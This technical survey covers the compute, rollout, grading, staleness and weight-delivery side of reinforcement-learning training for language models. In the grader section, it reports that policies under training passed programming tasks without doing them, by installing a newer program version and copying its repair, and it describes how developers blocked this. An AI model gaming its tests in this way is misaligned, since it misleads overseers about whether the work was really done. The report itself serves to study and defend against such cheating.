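The table also applies to easy tasks, because a pass rate of 95 percent wastes as many groups as one of 5 percent. At 5 percent with groups of eight, developers must generate three groups for each useful one, so k is 3. At 1 percent, k is 13, so hard tasks can occupy about 25 generating chips for every learning chip at the earlier utilisation rates.

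Larger groups waste fewer rollouts, but they do not produce more correct answers. At a pass rate of 5 percent, 64 attempts yield 3.2 correct rollouts on average, whether they form one group of 64 or eight groups of 8. The smaller groups already use nearly all of these, because a group with one correct rollout is discarded only if the other seven are correct too. The larger group mostly adds failures for the learner to process. For pass rate p and group size G, the expected absolute advantage per rollout is 2p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), which rises by only an eighth between groups of 8 and groups of 64. The benefits of a larger group are a more accurate average and a better chance that the learner gets something from a hard task each time it comes up.

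### More attempts at each task

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested much larger groups on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per prompt. The team then continued training on 64 H100s with 512 rollouts per prompt and, for comparison, with 16.

| | Extra training time | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
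|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts | 123 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts | 174 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The share of rollouts from groups with mixed results rose from 41 to 62 percent. Generation also sped up from 36.5 to 72.4 rollouts per second, partly because more rollouts shared each read of the weights.

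After about 140 hours, the model trained with 512 rollouts per prompt solved 0.33 percentage points more problems than the one trained with 16, a small but real gain across more than 10,000 results. For the 512-rollout run, Liu and colleagues also used a quarter as many prompts per step, so each step trained on 65,536 rollouts instead of 8,192, and they raised the learning rate to match. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger batch, and how large a batch one update can use is a separate limit. They did not test any group size between 16 and 512.

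The experiment's results are mixed for a pool. Larger groups gave the generators about five times as many rollouts to produce at each step, but they gave the learner eight times as many to train on, so k fell from 2.4 to 1.6.

Probably no single group size (the number of rollouts per problem) is best for all runs. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the most efficient size rises with the computing budget and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model and on the number and difficulty of the problems. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual size, and 64 for writing low-level programs for graphics chips, a hard speciality.

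### Training on a selection

Developers can also raise k on purpose by generating many rollouts and training only on the most informative ones. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) proposes keeping the subset whose scores vary most, which always combines some of the highest-scoring rollouts with some of the lowest-scoring. If rollouts can only pass or fail, the subset contains equal numbers of each, provided there are enough. Generating 64 rollouts and keeping 16 makes k equal to 4, which requires 7.6 generating chips per learning chip at the earlier utilisation rates.

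Selecting among finished rollouts saves work only for the learner. In the tool-calling experiments, updates took most of the time, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* reports that selection gave better results with the same method in the same time or less. In the *Olmo 3* runs, the learner was already waiting for rollouts, so discarding finished ones would have made the wait longer. A pool with many generators and one small learner is closer to the tool-calling case, so it can discard some finished rollouts.

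The total computing that selection saves is less certain. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient. Some reduce the computing each rollout takes, and others reduce the number of rollouts needed. Only 12 had evidence of doing both, so a method that improves one may worsen the other.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

The tasks in Chen and colleagues' run with GLM-5 were too easy, and on average all 16 rollouts passed on 55 percent of the problems. The generators filled the queue quickly, but the system discarded so many groups that the learner could have processed rollouts five times as fast as they arrived, and the average score stayed flat. With better-matched problems, the same generators could have supplied up to about twice as many useful rollouts.

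Problems must be matched to the model throughout training, because a task that is hard at the start may be easy by the end. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on programming tasks with a system that retires tasks the model always solves or repeatedly fails, and each retirement leaves fewer tasks to train on.

The supply of usable tasks was smaller than it looked. *Arctic-SWE* began with 21,099 tasks from three public collections. Each task consisted of a bug report, tests and a reference repair. Running the tests eliminated 3,238 tasks, because the tests failed to run or did not distinguish the broken program from the repaired one. A language model then audited the remaining 17,861. It wrote deliberately wrong repairs, ran the tests on them, and checked whether the bug report mentioned everything the tests required. Only 7,500 tasks passed, 1,233 of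 them after the model had rewritten the bug report.

Large runs use up tasks much faster than that. Each update in *MiMo-V2.6* uses 1,568 groups, which comes to about 47,000 over the 30 updates on Xiaomi's published timeline. With a collection of 7,500 tasks, a run of that size would have to use each task about six times.

Xiaomi therefore creates tasks. Its agents turn published code changes, employees' requests and existing software into programming problems. For clerical work, they build imitations of office software with files and databases. For security tasks, the company uses OSS-Fuzz, a public programme that has collected tens of thousands of confirmed bugs in open-source software. Checking the programming tasks also takes rollouts, because an agent attempts each task four times and a second agent compares the results with the tests. A pool could do this work too, since it also consists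 of generating text.

### Sandboxes and processors

A mathematics problem needs only an answer checker, but a programming task needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project with its files and tools, for every rollout in progress. Patel and AJ note that most environments run on servers with ordinary processors and no graphics chips, so the capacity to generate rollouts and the capacity to run sandboxes have to grow together.

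*RollArt* measured the time spent on sandboxes while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks. A successful step took 366 seconds on average, of which generation took 54 percent, learning 23 percent and starting the sandboxes 15 percent. When some sandboxes failed, the average step took 513 seconds, and starting sandboxes took 78 percent of the rollout time. In Alibaba's production runs, such failures occurred about once every ten steps.

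When Chen and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous rollouts to 960, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. When they went back down to 96, generation became inefficient. The cause was a limit on their account with Modal, the company that supplied the sandboxes, and a later test at high concurrency ran reliably after Modal raised the limit. The failure is weak evidence of how many sandboxes are technically possible, but it still left the generators short of work.

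Sandboxes can run on the same machines as the generators. *Arctic-SWE* ran 252 sandboxes at once on the spare capacity of a single machine, which also held two learning chips and six generating chips. Generators in a pool could host their own sandboxes too, but they would have to download a software package for each task. *RollArt* attributes slow starts partly to many machines downloading these packages at the same time. A 2-gigabyte package takes nearly three minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, so it would make sense to run all 16 attempts at a task on one machine, which would need to download the package only once.

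Slow connections are also less suitable for tasks that involve images. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that a single rollout can accumulate gigabytes of data when the model repeatedly takes screenshots.

### Graders and their mistakes

Unit tests cost little to run, but every program that passes gets the same score. For most of its programming tasks, Xiaomi adds a grading agent that sees all the rollouts in a group. The agent reads the code, can run further tests, and ranks the programs that passed. Higher-ranked programs receive a larger share of the group's positive advantage. Grading cost about $330,000 in the larger model's run, or 12.7 percent of the total.

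Xiaomi tested the extra grading by training the smaller MiMo-V2.6 model on programming tasks with and without the ranking. Without it, rollouts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. With it, the pass rate kept rising through step 52 and length grew slowly. For some of the easier tasks, Xiaomi instead scores each passing program against a list of criteria written in advance. The model can then still learn from a group in which every rollout passes, so easy tasks stay useful for longer.

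Graders can run apart from the learner. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run whose whole grading system ran on a separate cluster. Sharing graders also reduces idle time, because a grader has work only when rollouts finish. In one of *RollArt*'s tests, four chips reserved for a grading model averaged 7.4 percent utilisation. Moving grading to a shared service raised the grading chips' utilisation from 6 to 88 percent.

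Grading mistakes are harder to fix than cost. *Arctic-SWE*'s audit found that a plausible but wrong repair earned full marks on 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks, or 30 percent. Training on these tasks can teach the policy to write wrong repairs, because it rewards any repair that passes.

Generating more rollouts does not correct for grader errors, which matter most on hard tasks. Suppose the grader passes one wrong answer in a hundred. On a task with a true success rate of 50 percent, about 1 percent of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. On a task with a success rate of 1 percent, a thousand rollouts contain 10 correct answers and about 10 wrong ones that pass, so about half the rewards go to wrong answers. Hard tasks, which can absorb the most rollouts, therefore need the most accurate graders.

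Policies also find ways to pass without doing the task. Xiaomi's agents, asked to repair an old version of a program, sometimes installed a newer version and copied the repair from it. In response, Xiaomi cut the sandboxes off from the network and deleted later versions from the project history. It then had another agent search the environments for loopholes, fixed those the agent found, and repeated the process until the agent found none. During training, the grading agent gave confirmed cheats a score of zero. These stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout, which could still mean up to about 500 of the 25,088 rollouts in each update, not counting any cheating that Xiaomi missed.

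Better graders can make training look less successful. When *Arctic-SWE* strengthened the tests for some rejected tasks, the policy scored lower on its training tasks but higher on unseen ones. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model initially scored 47.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. It scored 62.0 percent after training on 3,606 unaudited tasks and 65.0 percent after training on the audited collection. Most of the improvement therefore came without the audit, although the two runs differed in the number and origin of their tasks as well as in their quality.

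### The slowest rollouts

GRPO averages the scores of all the rollouts in a group, so one slow rollout delays the whole group. If one rollout in a hundred is very slow, a group of 16 has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 512 has a 99 percent chance. Large groups help with hard tasks, but they are delayed more often.

Mixing different kinds of task makes rollouts vary even more in length. Across the 25 task sources that Xiaomi measured, average rollout duration varied by a factor of 66 and the average number of tokens generated by a factor of 90. The slowest source needs 66 times as many rollouts in progress as the fastest to contribute the same number of groups, or more if a larger share of its groups provide no training signal. Each rollout takes up memory, and often a sandbox, until it finishes. After a fresh start, when no slow rollouts were under way yet,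 collecting a batch took about 1.8 times as long as in continuous operation.

Some delays come from poor allocation of work. *Arctic-SWE* at first assigned rollouts to its six generators regardless of how busy they were, and at one point a single generator had 186 requests while the others had 8. Many groups finished too late for the learner to use them. Sending each new group to the least busy generator cut the rollouts discarded for lateness from 27 to 0.8 per update, and the time per update from 22 minutes to 11.6. A pool of unequal machines would also need to account for each machine's speed, because a slow chip delays a group just as a long rollout does.

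In the Qwen run, Chen and colleagues dropped the last 60 percent of rollouts, which makes k equal to 2.5. Dropping them keeps generators busy but favours short rollouts, and therefore tasks that need little reasoning. Xiaomi instead pauses unfinished rollouts when a batch is complete and resumes them after the update. This keeps the long rollouts, but their first part comes from an older version of the policy.

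## How out of date can rollouts be before training suffers?

Rollouts that are a few updates old usually do little harm. At eight updates or more, some runs learn more slowly and others collapse, although corrections have kept small models learning with delays of more than a hundred updates. A rollout's staleness is the number of updates between the policy version that generated it and the current one. Staleness is zero only if the learner waits for new rollouts before every update, which leaves many chips idle.

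### Idle chips

*Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system built at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong. When a 32-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems on it, the average rollout took 290 seconds and the longest took 828. Suppose generators start a whole batch of such rollouts at once, and the learner needs 300 seconds to turn the batch into an update.

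In synchronous training, the learner waits 828 seconds for the last rollout, and then the generators wait 300 seconds for the update. In one-step-behind training, the generators write the next batch while the learner works on the previous one. The learner finishes first and waits for the slowest rollout, so a new batch starts every 828 seconds. In fully asynchronous training, a generator starts a new rollout as soon as one finishes, and the learner updates the policy whenever it has enough finished rollouts. A batch's worth of rollouts arrives about every 290 seconds, so the learner hardly ever waits.

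| | Time per update | Learner busy | Generator places in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 1,128 seconds | 27% | 26% |
| One step behind | 828 seconds | 36% | 35% |
| Fully asynchronous | 300 seconds | 100% | 97% |

Real gains are smaller. A generator produces each rollout more slowly when it is full, and asynchronous training keeps it full. Many synchronous systems also switch all their chips between generating and learning, so no separate learner sits idle, although most of the chips still wait for the slowest rollouts. On mathematics problems, Laminar processed 2.56 times as many tokens per second as verl, a synchronous system, on average across several model and cluster sizes. The largest gain was about 5.5 times. *Relax* (2026) reports that AReaL, a fully asynchronous system that Fu, Gao and colleagues published in 2025, sped up training by up to 2.77 times.

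Processing more tokens helps only if the model learns as much from each one. When Sheng and colleagues plotted reward against hours of training, verl improved faster than AReaL and two other asynchronous designs, even though those designs processed more tokens. With Laminar, a 7-billion-parameter model learned 1.77 times as fast as with verl, and a 32-billion-parameter model learned 1.59 times as fast. Laminar's developers made the comparison and also wrote two of the competing versions, so I would put little weight on the ranking. The comparison does show that stale rollouts can cancel out the gain from processing tokens faster.

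### Estimating staleness

A rule of thumb is:

staleness ≈ (rollout time + waiting time + weight delivery time) ÷ time per update

Waiting time runs from the end of a rollout to the update that uses it. Weight delivery time is how long new weights take to reach the generator. With one update every two minutes, the rule gives:

| | Rollout | Waiting | Weight delivery | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
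| Short mathematics problem | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | 3.5 |
| Same problem, slow delivery | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 18 |
| Hour-long agent task | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | 31 |

Slow delivery increases staleness fivefold for the short problem, but would increase it by only about half for the agent task, to 45.5. Distant generators with slow connections are therefore better suited to long tasks, if training can tolerate the staleness that those tasks cause even with fast delivery.

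A slow rollout also makes the rest of its GRPO group staler. If the slowest rollout takes 14 minutes, one that finishes in 5 minutes waits another 9, and its staleness rises from 3.5 to 8.

Researchers measure staleness in different units, so published figures are not always directly comparable. Sheng and colleagues report that staleness in Laminar was typically under 3 training iterations and never above 4. Each iteration in their main experiments contained 16 updates, so a staleness of 4 iterations corresponds to about 64 updates. Their figures also exclude any time that finished rollouts spend waiting. Even verl's rollouts in these experiments were 15 updates old by the last update of each batch, because verl also split each batch into 16 updates.

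### Why old rollouts mislead the learner

The gradient should reflect the current policy's outputs. Suppose the task is to count multiples of 3 or 5, and an older policy used a formula in 10 percent of its rollouts and listed the numbers in the rest. The current policy uses the formula half the time. A batch of 100 rollouts from the older policy contains only 10 with the formula, so the learner gets too little information about the current policy's mistakes with it. Most of the update goes to listing, which the policy now uses less often. The gradient is biased, meaning that it would be wrong on average even with unlimited stale rollouts.

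Weighting each rollout by its importance ratio corrects this. The ratio is the probability of a piece of text under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Each rollout with the formula has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so the 10 rollouts count as 50. The average is now right but noisier, because half of it depends on 10 rollouts.

The ratios of individual tokens multiply over a long text. If the current policy makes every token 0.1 percent more likely, the ratio for a rollout of 10,000 tokens is about 22,000, enough to outweigh the rest of the batch. GRPO therefore usually weights each token by its own ratio. These ratios vary much less but leave some bias, because they correct for the probability of each token but not for the probability of the text before it.

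GRPO also limits the effect of large ratios by clipping. For a token with ratio r in a rollout with advantage A, the learner tries to increase

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip forces r into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token from a successful rollout stops influencing the update once its probability has risen by more than 20 percent, and a token from a failed rollout stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20 percent. Clipping does not cover every case. A token from a failed rollout with a ratio of 5 still counts five times.

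He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, analyse this trade-off mathematically for algorithms that use one ratio per rollout. Without clipping, the gradient stays right on average, but its noise grows with the delay. Clipping controls the noise but reintroduces bias, because more rollouts fall outside the range as they age. In their bound, the penalty for delay depends on the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) multiplied by the delay. Halving the learning rate would allow twice the delay for the same penalty, but learning would be slower. A staleness of 10 can therefore damage one run but not another.

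### Setting a limit

Asynchronous systems often limit staleness with a rule:

v(learner) − v(rollout) ≤ K

Here v is the version number of the weights, and K is the largest difference the operator allows. When K is 0, training is synchronous.

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan applies this limit without interrupting or discarding long rollouts. Several versions of the policy run side by side. A rollout finishes on the version that started it, while new rollouts start on the latest one. The oldest version stays in service until all its rollouts have reached the learner, and only then can the system move on. As old rollouts finish, the system reassigns machines to newer versions.

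On 64 Nvidia H800 chips with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut the time per step when only generation was running from 14.9 to 1.8 minutes and made whole steps 1.56 times as fast. With K at 1 or 3, the reward stayed close to that of synchronous training over 100 steps, though it rose somewhat more slowly with K at 3. A hundred steps is a short test, since runs with staler rollouts have collapsed only after 130 steps or more.

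A strict staleness limit makes updates less frequent for long tasks. In the hour-long agent task, 62 minutes pass between the release of the weights and the use of the resulting rollout in an update, so keeping staleness to 3 means updating only about every 21 minutes. The extra time could be used to collect more rollouts for each update, if the learner benefits from them. Discarding rollouts over the limit would allow faster updates but, as He and colleagues point out, it favours short responses, just as dropping the slowest rollouts does.

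### New weights in the middle of a rollout

AReaL instead interrupts unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive, loads the weights and continues the text with the new policy. Xiaomi pauses and resumes rollouts, which has a similar effect. If three successive versions each generate a third of a rollout, and the learner uses it one update after the last version, the tokens are 3, 2 and 1 updates old, or 2 on average. If the first version had generated the whole rollout, all the tokens would be 3 updates old.

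Each time the weights change mid-rollout, the generator has to rebuild its key-value cache, because the stored results came from the old weights. To do this, it processes the whole text again, which takes longer as the rollout grows. DORA avoids this work and processed 11 to 17 percent more tokens per second than a version of Meituan's system that changed weights mid-rollout.

It is less clear whether mixing versions also harms learning. Sheng and colleagues blame mixing for part of AReaL's slower progress, but AReaL and Laminar also differ in their software and training algorithms. Other researchers have had good results with mixed rollouts.

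### Different software, different probabilities

A generator and a learner with identical weights can still assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they usually run different software, which rounds numbers and orders calculations differently. The difference is larger if the generator uses 8-bit weights. In a mixture of experts, a rounding difference can send a token to a different part of the model. The importance ratio is therefore not exactly 1 even for a fresh rollout.

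Some algorithms calculate two ratios, one for staleness and one for the difference in software. To separate them, the learner has to recalculate each token's probability with the old weights. If the weights changed several times during a rollout, the learner would have to keep every version.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* by using the probability that the generator recorded when it wrote the token. A single ratio then reflects both staleness and software differences. The learner ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a set range, whether the rollout succeeded or failed. The range was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for programming. The upper limit also excludes high-ratio tokens from failed rollouts, which ordinary clipping lets through.

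The experiment used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Its last good score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was 84.2 percent. With the new rule, GRPO remained stable and scored 93.5 percent.

Hou and colleagues then removed the groups. The learner received one rollout per task and used it as soon as it finished. A second model, the value model, predicted the score that the group average had estimated before. This raised the AIME score to 97.3 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, the model trained this way scored 29.8 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GRPO with the new rule and 23.0 percent before training. In a pool of unequal machines, the learner would no longer have to wait for the slowest rollout in a group. But it also has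 to train the value model.

### Too many generators

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides staleness into two parts. Generation staleness builds up while a generator writes the rollout, and waiting staleness after the rollout is finished. If a rollout starts on model version 100, finishes when the learner has reached version 103 and goes into training at version 108, it has 3 updates of generation staleness and 5 of waiting staleness.

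Staleness from waiting grows when generators produce rollouts faster than the learner can use them. If the learner takes 144 rollouts per update and 1,440 are queued, a new rollout waits for 10 updates. Adding generators to a pool can therefore harm training as well as waste computing power, because each surplus rollout makes those behind it wait longer.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with different limits on how stale rollouts could be. Higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly at 8, the highest they tried. They then developed PACE, which discards surplus rollouts when too many are waiting.

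Choosing which rollouts to discard is difficult because discarding the stalest would again favour short, easy problems. PACE counts waiting staleness in full but adjusts generation staleness according to how much the policy has changed. When new weights arrive mid-rollout, PACE recalculates the probabilities of the text generated so far. If those probabilities have barely changed, it largely disregards the generation staleness.

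The table gives average scores on six sets of competition problems, each taken from the best evaluation in the first 300 updates.

| | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Asynchronous with PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 41.1% | 36.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, with a code tool | 45.1% | 29.2% | 47.9% |

In a timing test on six chips, an update took 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 seconds with asynchronous training and 28 seconds with PACE. PACE therefore recovered the lost accuracy with little loss of speed. The large gain with the code tool is harder to interpret, because the PACE run had four generating chips and the ordinary asynchronous run had two. Discarding the stalest rollouts without the adjustment also helped, but less, with scores of 39.2 and 45.8 percent.

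### Collapse and how to prevent it

Stale rollouts can slow learning or, worse, make training collapse. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with fixed amounts of staleness. The synchronous run was stable, but reward and accuracy collapsed at around step 220 with a staleness of 8, around step 150 with 16, and around step 130 with 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

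Xu and colleagues found that successive gradients began to point in similar directions before training on stale rollouts collapsed, which makes this alignment a warning sign. In synchronous training, the directions of successive gradients were almost unrelated. At a staleness of 16, the alignment began around step 80, about 70 steps before the collapse. A likely reason is that stale rollouts still contain mistakes the learner has already corrected, so it makes the same correction again and overshoots.

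Gradient Alignment Control (GAC) compares each gradient with the previous one. If the two are too similar, it shrinks the part they share. If they are extremely similar, it skips the update. With a staleness of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.0 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks under ordinary GRPO and 53.7 percent with GAC, compared with 53.8 percent for synchronous training. On all four models tested, GAC came within about half a percentage point of synchronous training.

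He and colleagues studied much longer delays. Their algorithm, GMC-GRPO, calculates one importance ratio per rollout and limits the average ratio of each group. For example, if four rollouts have ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 5.6, their average is 2.0. With a limit of 1.2, the algorithm multiplies all four ratios by 0.6. An older method, TIC-GRPO, would discard the fourth rollout because its own ratio is above the limit, even though the current policy has become much more likely to write it.

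With a fixed delay of 128 updates, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.0 percent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with GMC-GRPO. It scored 55.4 percent with TIC-GRPO and 35.3 percent with ordinary GRPO. Without a delay, all three ended up at about the same level. He and colleagues also simulated a system in which longer rollouts arrive later, with average delays of about 160 updates for the smallest model and 140 for the others. These are the average scores on six benchmarks:

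| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| GAC | 21.5% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| GMC-GRPO | 41.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

GAC was no better than ordinary GRPO here, although it had almost closed the gap at a staleness of 16. Its developers tested it only up to a staleness of 32. At four or five times that delay, correcting the importance ratios probably matters more than the direction of successive gradients. The table ranks the methods but does not show how much the delay reduced accuracy.

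Laminar's models kept improving with a standard form of clipping even though some of their rollouts were about 64 updates old, so a staleness of 8 does not always make training collapse. Differences in learning rate, batch size and length of training could all explain why Xu and colleagues' runs collapsed at a much lower staleness.

### Evidence from large models

Asynchronous training works on very large models. Meituan used DORA to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a mixture of experts with about 500 billion parameters, on 4,096 chips. Hu and colleagues report that asynchronous training made the company's runs two to four times as fast with no loss of quality, and that the runs used ordinary clipping to handle stale rollouts. Hou and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-5.2 used the single-rollout method on that model, which has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. But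 the detailed comparisons used much smaller models. Those for DORA's staleness limits used a model with 32 billion parameters, and those for the single-rollout method used one with 30 billion. Li and colleagues also tested PACE on a 30-billion-parameter model, and it remained competitive with synchronous training.

The evidence for GAC and GMC-GRPO comes from mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Anyone training a large model on hour-long tasks in a scattered pool would have to either assume that these corrections still work there or update the model less often so that the rollouts don't become too out of date.

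## How do new weights reach distant rollout machines?

A learner can keep distant generators up to date by sending a weight delta, which contains only the weights whose stored values have changed since the last version, usually 1 or 2 percent of the total. Sending a full copy of a large model after every update often takes too long. Jiang and colleagues, who built NVIDIA's delivery system NeMo-DCR, found that a full 2.2-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model took 87.5 minutes to travel between two of Amazon's cloud regions. It went through object storage, a cloud service that holds files for other machines to download. With an update every two minutes, that delay would put the generators about another 44 updates behind the learner.

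New weights arrive much faster within a cluster than over the internet. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports sending a full copy of a 30-billion-parameter model between two groups of chips in one cluster in 335 milliseconds. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites an average delivery time of 14 minutes for a model of similar size in INTELLECT-2, a run over the internet.

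The table gives transfer times for a full copy at two bytes per weight, and for a delta one hundredth of that size.

| Connection | 32 billion parameters, full copy | Delta | 1 trillion parameters, full copy | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 85 minutes | 51 seconds | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 8.5 minutes | 5 seconds | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 51 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |

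Deltas also restore most of the generators' advantage in operations per byte. A generator for the 32-billion-parameter model performs 1 million operations per byte if it downloads a full copy after every million tokens. Downloading a 640-megabyte delta instead raises this to 100 million. The delta is still 80 times as large as the 8 megabytes of rollouts that the generator sends back.

### Why so few weights change

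The learner usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number, but the learner and the generators both compute with a copy rounded to BF16, a 16-bit format. BF16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, an update moves a weight by roughly 0.000001, which seldom changes the rounded value.

For example, 0.02002 and 0.02014 are neighbouring values in BF16, and the rounding boundary between them is at about 0.0200806. If an update moves the precise weight from 0.020050 to 0.020051, the rounded value stays at 0.02002. If it moves the weight from 0.020080 to 0.020081, the rounded value changes to 0.02014. The 32-bit copy keeps the small change in the first case, so later updates can add to it.

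If the precise weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, then

share of stored values that change ≈ size of the step ÷ spacing between stored values

For weights near 0.02, this means about 0.8 percent change per step. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.6 to 1.2 percent per step in six open models, but only over the first five steps of training, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In steps 6 to 15, about 2 percent of the weights changed in two Qwen3 models. A separate run of 50 steps averaged 1.2 percent.

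The close match with the formula is partly luck. Smaller weights have finer spacing, so the formula predicts that 1 in 15 weights near 0.002 would change. But the AdamW optimizer's steps are much smaller than the learning rate when a weight's gradient keeps changing sign. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The formula gives 2.5 percent for weights near 0.02, but only about 1 percent of all weights changed per update over 400 updates.

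In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that over 95 percent of weights stayed the same at the tenth step of training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They attribute this to the design of reinforcement learning algorithms, which often penalise a policy for moving far from an earlier version. This does keep the steps small, but rounding better explains why most stored values do not change at all. Miahi and Belilovsky used no such penalty, and few stored weights changed even though about 99 percent of the gradient's values were non-zero. They also cite earlier work in which training entirely in 32-bit numbers removed the effect.

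A generator can skip versions without needing a much larger delta. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, fewer than 2 percent of weights differed between versions 8 updates apart, and fewer than 3 percent between versions 32 updates apart. Fetching one delta every eight updates therefore takes far less data than fetching eight separate deltas, although the rollouts become staler.

### One delivery, step by step

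NeMo-DCR delivers an update as follows.

1. The learner compares the 16 bits of each weight with those of the previous version, which it keeps in ordinary memory. For a model with 550 billion parameters spread over 32 learning chips, this takes about 36 gigabytes per chip.
2. The learner notes where each change belongs. Learners and generators divide a model among their chips differently, so the learner uses the names and positions in the file format of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Both sides can read this format, and each generating chip picks out the changes to its own part of the model.
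3. The learner encodes the changes. For most weights, it sends a mask of the bits that differ. Going from 0.02002 to 0.02014 changes only the last of the 16 bits, so the mask is fifteen zeros and a one. Long runs of zeros compress well. Where a mask would not work, because the generator stores a converted version of the weight, the learner sends the new value.
4. The learner sends the first changes while it is still looking for the rest. They travel through object storage, or directly to one machine at the far end that passes them on to the others.
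5. The generators write the changes into their existing weights. In asynchronous training, they keep generating until the whole delta has arrived and pause only to write it in.
6. Once every generator has confirmed the new version, the learner uses it as the basis for the next delta.

If a generator crashes during delivery, the others may have a mixture of old and new weights. Applying a mask twice restores the old value, so sending the masks again could make this worse. Instead, the learner sends the new values on the second attempt, which gives the right result however much of the first attempt arrived. Jiang and colleagues tested this by killing a generator every five steps during 50-step runs with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average reward was 0.41, the same as in undisturbed runs with full copies. Second attempts took about 1.6 times as long as first ones.

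Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSE, always sends each changed weight's new value, along with its position. If 1 percent of the weights change in a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the 76 million new values take up 152 megabytes. Writing their positions as four-byte numbers would add 304 megabytes, twice as much as the values. PULSE instead stores the distance from one changed weight to the next. The average distance is 100, so most distances could fit in a single byte, and compression shrinks the file further.

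Each PULSE delta includes a checksum, a short code calculated from the complete new weights. If the code a generator calculates from its own copy doesn't match, the copy is wrong. The learner also publishes a full copy every 50 versions, so a generator that has missed some versions can download the latest full copy and apply the later deltas in order. For a 7-billion-parameter model on a connection of 400 megabits per second, an ordinary delivery took 3.9 seconds, including the check. Catching up with a full copy and nine deltas took 315 seconds.

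NeMo-DCR's learner waits for every generator to confirm before making the next update, so one slow connection can delay the whole run. That is acceptable for a few clusters under one operator. PULSE's generators fetch new versions independently, which works better for volunteers' machines that join and leave.

### How much time deltas save

Miahi and Belilovsky used PULSE to train 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on mathematics and programming over the public internet, with volunteers' machines generating the rollouts. The average upload was 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy. They also calculated the connection speed needed to keep chips busy 90 percent of the time if they computed for 50 seconds between deliveries and waited during each one. A model of this size would need 20 gigabits per second with full copies but only 0.2 with deltas.

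NVIDIA's tests of NeMo-DCR used much larger models. Jiang and colleagues placed 32 chips for training in one Amazon region and 64 chips for generating rollouts in another, with connections that peaked at 5 gigabits per second per machine. They artificially changed 3 or 5 percent of the weights, more than they had seen change in real training. For models from 30 billion to 1 trillion parameters, delivery was 12 to 40 times as fast as sending a full checkpoint. Delivering the update for the trillion-parameter model, which they made by doubling the layers of a smaller one, took 150 to 300 seconds, compared with 87.5 minutes for a full checkpoint.

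This gap would have been narrower if the baseline had sent full copies more efficiently. Each of the eight generating machines downloaded the whole checkpoint. If each had downloaded a different eighth and copied the rest from its neighbours over a fast local network, the download could in principle have taken about an eighth of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also estimate that faster delivery would make a synchronous training step for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. They calculated this from published rollout times and did not train the model. In asynchronous training, generators keep working during delivery, so the main benefit would be rollouts from more recent weights.

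A separate comparison used real updates that changed about 2 percent of the weights. ByteCheckpoint sends full copies, while AReaL-DTE, PULSE and NeMo-DCR send deltas.

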